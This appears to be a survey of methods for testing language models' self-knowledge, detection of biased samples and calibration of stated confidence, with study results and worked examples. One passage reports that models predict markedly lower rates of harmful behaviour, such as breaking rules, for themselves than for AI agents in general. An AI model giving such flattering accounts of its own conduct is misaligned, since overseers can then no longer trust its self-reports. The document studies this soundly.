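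There, the question about the model itself did better than the general question, with correlations of 0.11 against −0.09 for breaking rules and 0.22 against 0.02 for handing customers over to a human. But each correlation is based on only seven conditions per model, and other models' answers did about as well (0.24 and 0.21). Across all evaluations, predictions from the exact items also added a little information beyond the other models' measured behaviour. That may reflect some self-knowledge, or only a good reading of the items.

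Asking about the model itself had a clearer effect on how high the predicted rates were. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, predictions averaged 15 points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. Predictions of accuracy, where a high rate is good, were higher for the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the ones they had planned. Still, asking about AI agents in general will probably give a less flattering estimate of how often a model misbehaves, and one at least as accurate.

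*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether models know their own behaviour, not whether they know their training data. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models describe themselves generically because they have learned from text about AI assistants. Models could easily describe their training data generically for the same reason, but the paper's experiments do not show this.

### Models trained to describe themselves

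Some fine-tuning experiments have had more favourable results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models can describe tendencies they learned in training. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) takes such results as evidence that models have real access to information about their own states.

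These findings are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar, because the tasks differ. Binder and colleagues asked about the response to a single prompt, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* asks for a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to report a property of its response to a single prompt because the computation for that prompt already contains the property, whereas no single computation contains a rate across many situations. They did not test this explanation directly. They also consider other models' measured behaviour a stricter control than a second model trained on a limited record.

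Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved their self-prediction for the kind of question used in training, but the gains did not transfer broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour. For example, a model that gives in to 40% of challenges might learn to report 40% while the same training lowers the true rate to 25%, so its report would be out of date. A tester therefore has to measure the behaviour again after fine-tuning.

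A correct self-description can also have a mundane cause. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers to 500 prompts with words from a list of 50 random labels. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although no such questions had appeared in training. The paper explains this by saying that the model had learned to reuse its answer to a prompt as its answer to a question about that prompt, which doesn't require it to inspect its own workings.

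False reports are another risk. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents small add-ons that improve a model's reports of behaviours researchers have deliberately trained into it. On models without those behaviours, the add-ons often produced reports of behaviours from the add-ons' own training examples. Any test of self-description therefore needs a control model that lacks the trait. A model might also describe a learned tendency accurately without being able to describe the data behind it. For example, it might report that it favours one brand of car but be unable to estimate how many of its training examples mentioned the brand.

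### Recovering the corpus from a model's output

Outsiders can learn quite a lot about a model's training data without asking the model to describe it. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a small classifier to tell three web corpora apart. They then had three base models, each trained on one of these corpora, generate 8,192 texts each from a single starting token. The classifier identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the generated texts, almost as often as for the original texts (89.76%). Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

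Much of this fingerprint may be formatting. In a separate test on original texts from two web corpora, Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar formatting, and accuracy at telling the corpora apart fell from 87% to 72%. A corpus can therefore be recognisable without being skewed in a way that would affect an answer about diabetes.

The same approach can estimate how much of a corpus came from each source. Mansour and Heckel had two models with published training mixtures write 2,048 texts each and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The counts came close to the true shares for most sources. The classifier assigned almost no texts to academic papers or the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when the model had trained on neither. The main errors were in dividing texts between a general web crawl and C4, a filtered corpus drawn from that crawl. *Not-Just-Scaling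 Laws* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.916 between the share of web content in models' free-running output and in their known corpora. Estimates that were all 20 percentage points too high could still correlate perfectly, so the correlation does not show that the two shares match.

The classifier needs examples of every candidate source, so it cannot identify one that the tester has not thought of. The method also depends on the model writing freely, but an assistant given a single token tends to offer help instead of producing text that resembles its training data. The method is therefore much less useful for testing an assistant whose developer has not released the base model.

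### Tracing a bias to a training stage

Comparing the versions from each training stage, as in the sampling tests on OLMo 2, can also show when a bias appeared. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo 3 7B in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, using 4,442 requests for a random choice. They call a bias deep if it persists when the request is reworded and shallow if it does not. After training on example answers, the model named the monarch every time they asked for a random popular butterfly, and in 93% of everyday scenarios that posed the same question. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time, but in only 13% of the reworded scenarios.

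The base model had a deep bias on 9.8% of the requests and a shallow one on 8.0%. Training on example answers raised these shares to 10.8% and 25.0%, and by the end of post-training they were 12.6% and 38.9%. Most deep biases therefore seem to come from pretraining, while post-training mainly added shallow ones, where the answer depends on the wording. The fine-tuned model's favourite answer matched the base model's in 62% of cases where the bias was deepest and 21% of cases where it was shallowest.

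It is easier to find the training stage that introduced a bias than the text responsible for it. Vo and colleagues searched the published fine-tuning examples and could trace only a small fraction of biases to a particular example. Šekrst had more success with the stock phrase "As an AI language model". It did not occur in the Pile and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, an open corpus that Šekrst uses as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data. In OLMo 2's example dialogues, it appeared between about 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens. A model's statements about itself may therefore come largely from dialogues its developers selected, so a fluent answer about its training data may be one it was taught to give.

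### Why tests for individual documents often fail

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. One common method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the document's least likely tokens, assuming that unseen text contains more tokens with very low probability. To test this method, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its "members" are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which a model of the time had probably seen, and its "non-members" are pages about events from 2023 onwards, which the model could not have seen.

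But a tester can separate these groups without a model, because text about 2023 looks different from text about 2016. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on word counts. When it wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, it identified 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published method with access to a model. Even checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%. Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight benchmarks they examined, though sometimes only narrowly. On one that compared academic papers from two consecutive months, they identified 2.7% of members and the best published method identified 2.5%, with 1% of non-members wrongly flagged.

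The published methods may still detect membership, but these benchmarks cannot show that they do. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose training and held-out texts come from a clean split of the same collection, such as the Pile. Fu and colleagues review studies that made such comparisons on the Pile and found several methods close to random guessing. In their own experiments, membership inference on pretraining data could also be about as bad as guessing. They suggest that models may learn the distribution of their data without memorising most individual documents. That would explain why a few thousand outputs can reveal the proportions of a corpus even though the presence of a single document cannot be detected.

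Even word-for-word reproduction of a passage does not prove that the passage was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages exactly after researchers had filtered those passages out of the training data. The filters worked by matching strings of words, so near-copies could remain.

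## Testing whether a model notices a biased sample in the data it is given

The relevant data are often in the prompt, not in the training corpus. A doctor might paste in a table of patient records and ask a model whether an exposure is associated with an illness. Those records can be skewed too, but some skews leave no trace in the data, so a tester first has to work out which ones a model could detect.

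### When a sample can reveal its own bias

Suppose an illness affects 5% of younger people and 15% of older people, and the two groups are the same size. The true rate is 10%. A survey that recruits four older people for every younger one will find 13%. Anyone who knows the population's ages can spot this and correct it by giving each record a weight:

w(x) = P(x) / P(x | S = 1)

Here x stands for the recorded characteristics and S = 1 means a person is in the sample. Each older person gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each younger person 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the rate back to 10%. The method needs some people from every group, because no weight can make up for a missing group.

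Reweighting also requires that ill and healthy people of the same age are equally likely to take part, as they were here. Bayes' rule shows what happens when they are not:

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

The left side is the rate in the sample, and P(y | x) is the rate in the population. If the outcome y has no effect on who is included, the two inclusion probabilities cancel and the rates are equal. If it does, many combinations of true rates and inclusion probabilities would produce the same sample.

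Imagine a town of 1,000 people, half of them exposed to some chemical. The illness affects 10% of each half, so the exposure makes no difference. A clinic records all the exposed people who are ill, half of the unexposed people who are ill, and a tenth of the healthy people:

| | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the town | 50 | 50 |
| Healthy people in the town | 450 | 450 |
| Ill people in the records | 50 | 25 |
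| Healthy people in the records | 45 | 45 |
| Share of the records showing illness | 53% | 36% |

The exposure looks dangerous in the records. A random sample from a different town, where the exposure really is dangerous, could have produced the same 165 records, so we can't determine which town the records came from by analysing them alone.

Outside knowledge can reveal that the sample is biased. Someone who knows that about 10% of the town is ill will wonder why 45% of the records show illness. But knowing the town's overall rate isn't enough to correct the comparison between exposed and unexposed people. Scaling the ill and healthy records to match the town's totals gives illness rates of 13% for exposed people and 7% for unexposed people, so the exposure still appears to nearly double the risk. Recovering the true rate of 10% in both groups requires knowing how often the clinic records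 each kind of person.

Heckman formalised selection bias in economics in 1979. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) credits Zadrozny (2004) and Cortes and colleagues (2008) with establishing the distinction used here: importance weighting can correct selection that depends only on the inputs, but identifying selection that depends on the outcome requires knowledge from outside the biased sample. A language model has one possible advantage over an ordinary statistical program, because its pretraining may have supplied that knowledge. It is uncertain how much this helps, since models estimated population rates poorly in the US survey tests.

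### Samples skewed on purpose

INCONVENIENT is a benchmark for prediction from unrepresentative samples. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues split each of 200 public tabular datasets in half and used one half as the test set, to represent the population. They fitted a linear or logistic regression to the other half, giving each feature a coefficient for the direction and strength of its link with the outcome. They then selected subsets of this second half in which chosen coefficients were exaggerated, weakened or reversed.

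An algorithm scores each record by how far it would push a coefficient in the desired direction. To reverse a positive link between smoking and heart disease, for example, it scores healthy smokers above ill ones. It fits a regression to the highest-scoring records and adds more until the coefficient reaches the target. If the coefficient never reaches it, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues drop the case. As in the clinic, inclusion depends on the outcome and the exposure together.

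The procedure produced about 15,500 skewed training samples. Seven standard prediction methods, none of them a language model, did much worse on the test sets after training on these samples than after training on representative ones. In the classification tasks, scores fell by an average of between 0.18 and 0.24 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. However, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues discarded every sample that lowered the score by less than 0.1, so these averages overstate the harm from a typical skewed sample. Tuning on held-out records could not reveal the problem, because those came from the same skewed sample.

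The paper's one test of a language model used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model received the coefficients from a skewed sample and had to use its knowledge of the subject to name the most suspicious features. The score, Recall@5, is the share of the five most distorted coefficients that are among the model's top five picks. It averaged 37.4% over 300 samples, or about two of the five, compared with 16.8%, or about one, for random picks. The model did best on exaggerated coefficients (42.7%), followed by those with reversed signs (36.7%) and weakened ones (32.7%).

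Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring. Changing one coefficient also changes others. In the classification tasks, the coefficients that the algorithm had not targeted typically changed by about as much as their original size. For some of the "most distorted" features, the distortion was therefore a side effect that knowledge of the subject would hardly predict. The original datasets may also have been skewed, in which case a model with accurate knowledge of the world could flag a real distortion and get no credit.

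The result suggests that the model had some relevant outside knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model would notice a biased sample, because the question already implied that some coefficients were suspicious. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues didn't ask whether the sample was biased. They also report no trials with coefficients from a representative sample, so we can't tell how often the model would have raised a false alarm.

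### Weighing a source of unknown reliability

A model that recognises its evidence may be unreliable has to decide how much weight to give it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured this with a game that has an exact answer. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue ones. The model is told the proportions and shown one chip from an unidentified urn. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model is not told this. It has to estimate how reliable the participant is and then which urn the chips came from.

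If a share p of the red urn's chips are red, the blue urn has the same share of blue chips, and the participant's reliability is q, then a red report has these probabilities:

P(red report | red urn) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(red report | blue urn) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the probability of a red report is 0.62 under the red urn and 0.38 under the other urn. If both urns are equally likely at the start and the model sees a red chip itself, the probability of the red urn rises from 50% to 70%. A red report then raises it to 79%. If the report's reliability, q, were 0.5, a red report would be equally likely under both urns, so the probability would stay at 70%.

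Arnold and colleagues ran 660 sessions with each of ten model configurations. The five models in this table account for nine of them, and the ranges cover low and high reasoning effort:

| Model | Gave the report no weight (reliability of exactly 0.5) | Trusted it completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30–31% | 6–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33–39% | 59–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8–23% | 0–1% |
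| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2–7% |

A safety filter blocked more than half of the sessions in the tenth configuration, which used Claude Fable 5.1. In every configuration, hardly any answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6, the range that indicates slight trust.

A reliability of 0.5 is not obviously a mistake when nothing is known about the participant. But several models' answers depended on irrelevant details, which is harder to defend. Models discarded the report more often when the participant was described as left-handed or tall. At high reasoning effort, Luna discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% of those from participants described as white. Terra, however, discarded reports from white participants somewhat more often than those from Black participants, and Opus discarded none from either group.

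When Arnold and colleagues added a warning that the participant's reports "are not always accurate", Luna at low effort discarded far more of them. It discarded 72% of reports from Black participants instead of 34%, and 37% of those from white participants instead of 13%. In the sessions where it gave the report any weight, it relied on it only slightly less (0.77 instead of 0.83). A tester who hints that a sample may be flawed could get the same reaction and mistake it for the model noticing the flaw on its own.

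Feedback worked better than warnings. In a twelve-round version, Arnold and colleagues scored the stated reliability and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Its updates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k true reports out of n. Scoring without revealing the truth backfired, and Luna stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds.

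The urn game tests whether a model discounts unreliable reports, not whether it notices a biased sample. False reports occur at random in the game, so the right response is to give the reports less weight. In the clinic example, every record is accurate, and the false association arises because the clinic left people out. Giving the records less weight would shrink that association but not remove it.

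### Evidence that someone has selected

Omission can also be deliberate. A drug company might show a model three favourable trials and withhold five others. Economists have studied when such omissions mislead a reader. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the basic result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose every car has an inspection score that its seller can prove. The seller of the best car will reveal its score, so buyers assume that the remaining cars are worse, which gives the seller of the next-best car a reason to reveal its score too. This continues until buyers take silence as a sign of a bad score. The argument fails if some cars have never been inspected and their sellers can't prove that, because sellers with bad scores can then pretend to have none.

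A test with selected evidence should therefore include the total amount of evidence that exists. If the prompt includes the fact that the company registered eight trials, the model can infer that five are missing and has reason to suspect their results. Without that number, it can at most respond with a question about how many trials there were.

There seems to be little direct research on how language models handle selective disclosure. The closest study, *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models know when a missing entry means "no". If penicillin is missing from a patient's complete allergy list, the patient has no recorded penicillin allergy, but if the model has only one page of the list, the answer is unknown. Across three families of models, models often recognised complete evidence from indirect cues but treated partial evidence as if it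 were complete. Different prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. A model that mistakes one page for the whole list will probably also mistake three trials for all the trials, although the study did not test that.

People can partly fill such gaps. In *Censor Detection* (Connor Desai, Kemp and Hayes, 2023), participants drew data from a possibly biased sample and then constructed the distribution of the larger population. They added missing values where observations were sparse or where the sample's shape conflicted with what they expected. For some distributions, a simple average of expectation and observation described their answers better than the ideal Bayesian calculation did. People therefore also relied on outside knowledge about the shapes that distributions usually have. The task would work well for testing language models, because the tester knows exactly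 which values are missing.

### Rating bias in clinical trials

A table alone doesn't show how people came to be in it, but a report of a clinical trial usually does. Reviewers of medical evidence rate such reports with RoB 2, a risk-of-bias tool published by the review organisation Cochrane. They answer factual questions about the trial, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five domains.

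Two of the domains, the randomisation process and missing outcome data, concern who ends up in the comparison. Randomisation should make the treatment groups alike at the start. Missing data can distort the result if, say, patients who get worse drop out. Neither domain covers whether the participants resemble the wider population, so a well-run trial on unusually healthy volunteers can still be rated low-risk.

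Studies of such ratings usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 80% of trials, when chance would produce 70%, have a kappa of 0.33. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, compared OpenAI's o3 with their own panel and with published reviews on 50 trials. They used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for neighbouring ratings:

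| Domain | o3 and the panel | Published reviews and the panel | o3 and published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Overall rating | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On missing data, o3 agreed with the panel about as well as the published reviews did. Low agreement with experts is hard to interpret when the experts disagree this much with each other, and the figures are imprecise because they come from 50 trials.

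o3 made errors in both directions. It gave a high-risk rating to 5 of the 11 trials that the panel rated as high risk overall, and to 12 of the other 39. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models raised too many concerns. It tested o3 and three other models from spring 2025, and their agreement with published RoB 2 ratings was close to chance (kappas from 0.06 to 0.13). Trained human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20. The models' ratings were also inconsistent. When a second researcher repeated the assessments, each model's two sets of ratings had a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.52.

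Some results look better, partly because of how researchers measure agreement. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reports that three models' yes-or-no ratings for randomisation matched human ones in about 93% to 98% of cases, but that exact ratings matched much less often. High agreement is easy to reach when one rating dominates. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, a rule that never rated randomisation as high risk would have agreed with the panel on whether the risk was high in 94% of trials. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) found moderate or better agreement for three of four models with a simpler rating tool. But they used only nine trials, their human raters were medical students, and their agreement coefficient tends to be higher than kappa when ratings are unevenly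 spread. The benchmark in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (2024) is larger, with 933 items on selection bias alone.

A correct rating may also rest on the wrong evidence. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an older version of the tool that has experts quote the text behind each rating. Depending on the model, between 32% and 48% of all answers were correct ratings whose supporting quotation did not match the expert's. Huang and colleagues call these blind guesses, which is too harsh because a match required an overlap of at least 0.8, measured as the text both sides quoted divided by all the text either side quoted. A model that quotes the expert's whole passage plus half as much text again scores only 0.67. Even when the quotations did match, the models gave the wrong rating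 in 19% to 40% of cases, which is a clearer sign of weakness.

### A paired test

None of these studies directly measures whether a model notices a biased sample without prompting, but the following design would. Each case has two versions, with the same records but different accounts of where they came from. In the clinic example, one version describes how the clinic came to record each kind of person, and in the other, researchers drew the people at random from the town's register. Multiplying the counts by ten makes it unreasonable for the model to attribute the difference to chance.

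The question should be an ordinary one, such as "How much more common is the illness among exposed people in this town?", with no hint that anything may be wrong. It asks about frequency rather than cause, so that a model cannot earn credit by raising doubts about causation. The tester then gives three separate marks:

| Mark | Clinic version | Random-sample version |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The answer warns that the way people entered the records distorts the comparison | The answer contains no such warning |
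| Naming | It identifies the clinic's failure to record half of the unexposed ill | Not applicable |
| Correcting | It gives 10% for both groups, or no difference | It keeps 53% and 36% |

The marks need to be separate because a model could warn about bias and still report a difference of 17 percentage points. If the description leaves out the recording rates, the model must say that the true difference cannot be calculated and ask for those rates to be marked correct. CausalPitfalls, a benchmark from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), also requires a valid correction for full credit. Like CausalGame, it includes selection bias.

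Warnings about bias in the random-sample version count as false alarms. Suppose there are 100 pairs. Model A warns about bias in 90 of the clinic versions and 80 of the random-sample versions, while Model B does so in 60 of the clinic versions and 5 of the random-sample versions. Model A catches more biased samples, but mostly because it warns about almost every sample. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives 10 percentage points for Model A and 55 for Model B. These rates are imprecise when there are few cases. For example, a model that raises no false alarms in nine unbiased cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

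Other pairs should remove the description, so that the model can detect the bias only from its knowledge of the world. One table might show lung cancer to be rarer among smokers, and the other might show the true pattern. A third set should use invented exposures and illnesses with no description. Nobody could detect a bias in this data, so a model is wrong to claim confidently that the sample is biased or that it is sound. The test cases should also cover several kinds of selection, such as share-price records that leave out companies that went bankrupt. Specialists often overlook this kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.2% of 164 papers on language models in finance discussed it.

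Finally, the tester can repeat every case with an instruction telling the model to check the sample for bias. If detection rises and false alarms do not, the model can find the bias but does not look for it unprompted. If both rise by the same amount, the instruction has only made the model more likely to report bias, whether or not the sample is biased.

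## Scoring a model's stated confidence

A model can give a wrong answer because it relied on a biased sample, misremembered a fact or slipped in a calculation. A user who can't check the answer has to rely on how confident the model says it is. To test that confidence, the tester chooses questions with checkable answers, records the model's confidence in each answer and scores it against whether the answer was correct.

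If the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident mistake. The questions also need to vary in difficulty, because if the model gets them all right, the test can't show whether it is less confident when it is wrong. The test needs many questions, because even with 100 answers given at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model could easily get anywhere from 61 to 79 right.

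### Obtaining the confidence

Token probabilities cost nothing extra if the service returns them, but they depend on how the model words its answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o produced three versions of the right answer, "ovary", and one wrong answer, the Fallopian tubes. Confidence based on token probabilities ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across the three versions of the right answer and was 0.75 for the wrong one.

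In a variant of this method, the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. In the ovary example, this gave a confidence of 1 for every version of the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. In Xia and colleagues' tests of nine models on four sets of factual questions, it was also the best method on average at separating right from wrong answers.

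Confidence can also be estimated from how often repeated answers agree. If the model gives the same answer in eight of ten calls, its confidence is 80%. This takes ten calls instead of one, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method fails when a model repeats a mistake. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues collected ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each of a set of trivia questions. For some questions, all ten answers agreed and were wrong. Post-training may make this problem worse, since the assistant versions varied their answers so little in Jang and colleagues' sampling tests.

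The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask for a number. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues instruct the model on each four-option question to give a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. But the model generates this number as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the chance of being right. Xia and colleagues asked Mistral Large for the genre of "Amen", a situation comedy. Its answers included drama, rap, rock and reggae, each with a stated confidence between 85% and 95%.

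The tester also needs a rule for replies without a usable number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Tao and colleagues leave out replies in the wrong format.

A tester with access to the network's internal states can train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right. This requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Hedging words such as "probably" also express confidence, but the tester has to convert them into numbers before scoring them.

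### Three scores for the same answers

For N answers, let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from the success rate. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin k, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers nₖ:

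ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Zero is the best possible value for both. The third score measures discrimination and has an unwieldy name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half:

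AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model gave every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose three models each get 70 of 100 questions right:

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every question | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
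| C | 95% on 60 questions (57 right), 32.5% on 40 questions (13 right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

For Model A, each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong answer adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (70 · 0.01 + 30 · 0.81)/100 = 0.25. Model C's AUROC is calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 70 · 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 · 27 = 1,539 pairs, and the two tie in 57 · 3 + 13 · 27 = 522. Counting each tie as half gives 1,800/2,100, or 0.86.

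Models B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only Model C's confidence helps a user find mistakes. A user with time to check 40 answers would choose the 40 to which Model C assigned 32.5% confidence and catch 27 of its 30 errors. Model B assigns every answer the same confidence, so the user would have to choose 40 at random and would catch about 12. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer.

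The Brier score reflects both properties. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (confₖ − accₖ)² + a(1 − a) − Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (accₖ − a)²

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, and the last term is the credit for separating easy questions from hard ones. Model A scores 0.04 + 0.21 − 0, Model B scores 0 + 0.21 − 0, and Model C scores 0 + 0.21 − 0.09.

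A model also can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting. If its chance of being right is q and it states c, the expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when c equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because Model C could replace all its confidences with 70% and keep its perfect ECE.

But the term a(1 − a) makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets 0.25 · 0.75 = 0.1875. That is lower, and so better, than Model B's 0.21, although Model B answers far more questions correctly. A more informative comparison is between each model's score and its own a(1 − a), which is the score it would get by stating its average accuracy every time.

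AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it depends on the order of the confidences and not on how high they are. If Model C halved all of its confidences, its AUROC would still be 0.86, even though it would then give 47.5% to answers that are right 95% of the time. An estimator can also get a high AUROC by judging the question without considering the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated one that gave every answer to a question the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator would help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two conflicting answers to the same question to trust.

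### The effect of post-training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate whether their own answers were true. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but that post-training made the match worse. One possible reason is that pretraining penalises a model for misjudging how likely the next token is, whereas post-training mostly rewards the answers that people prefer.

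Tao and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base models at every size, whether the confidence came from token probabilities, a stated number or hedging words.

The two findings may be compatible. To measure confidence, OpenAI used the probability of a single answer letter, while Tao and colleagues used the average probability of the tokens in the whole response. Tao and colleagues also left out replies in the wrong format, and since base models follow instructions poorly, the base and post-trained versions may have been scored on different questions. Post-training methods have also changed since GPT-4. A tester therefore can't assume that post-training has harmed or helped a given model's calibration.

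### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models from 2025 and earlier on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. More accurate models did not reliably give better confidence estimates. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but had poorly calibrated token probabilities. A large Qwen3 model in reasoning mode was about 15 percentage points less accurate, at 67%, but its confidence estimates from all three sources were among the best. Calibration and discrimination were largely unrelated across models. Reasoning helped, mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers with very high confidence.

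ConfidenceBench tested 15 models with stated confidence on 200 unpublished questions. Some involved mental simulation, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns a mug with a hole in it upside down. Others required exact arithmetic or a particular word from a well-known book, and a quarter were close to unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. The last column of this selection is a(1 − a), calculated from the reported accuracy:

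| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

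Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's comes from accuracy. Compared with stating the same confidence every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidences improved its score by 0.040, Claude's by 0.079 and the volunteer's by 0.103. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored as well by stating 69% every time. Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant confidence, although it is one of the newer models.

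ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of an honest random guesser. That sounds more damning than it is, because two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still beat a constant set to their own accuracy. The best models were too cautious on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% but guessed right considerably more often, perhaps because some of the options were more plausible than others.

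Overconfidence is much greater on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for it, reports a root-mean-square calibration error based on stated confidence. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. With the same bins, it is never smaller than the ECE.

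Some of the apparent overconfidence came from faults in the benchmark. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed 668 of the questions as sound, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. They then compared models on the original and revised versions, using only the questions without images:

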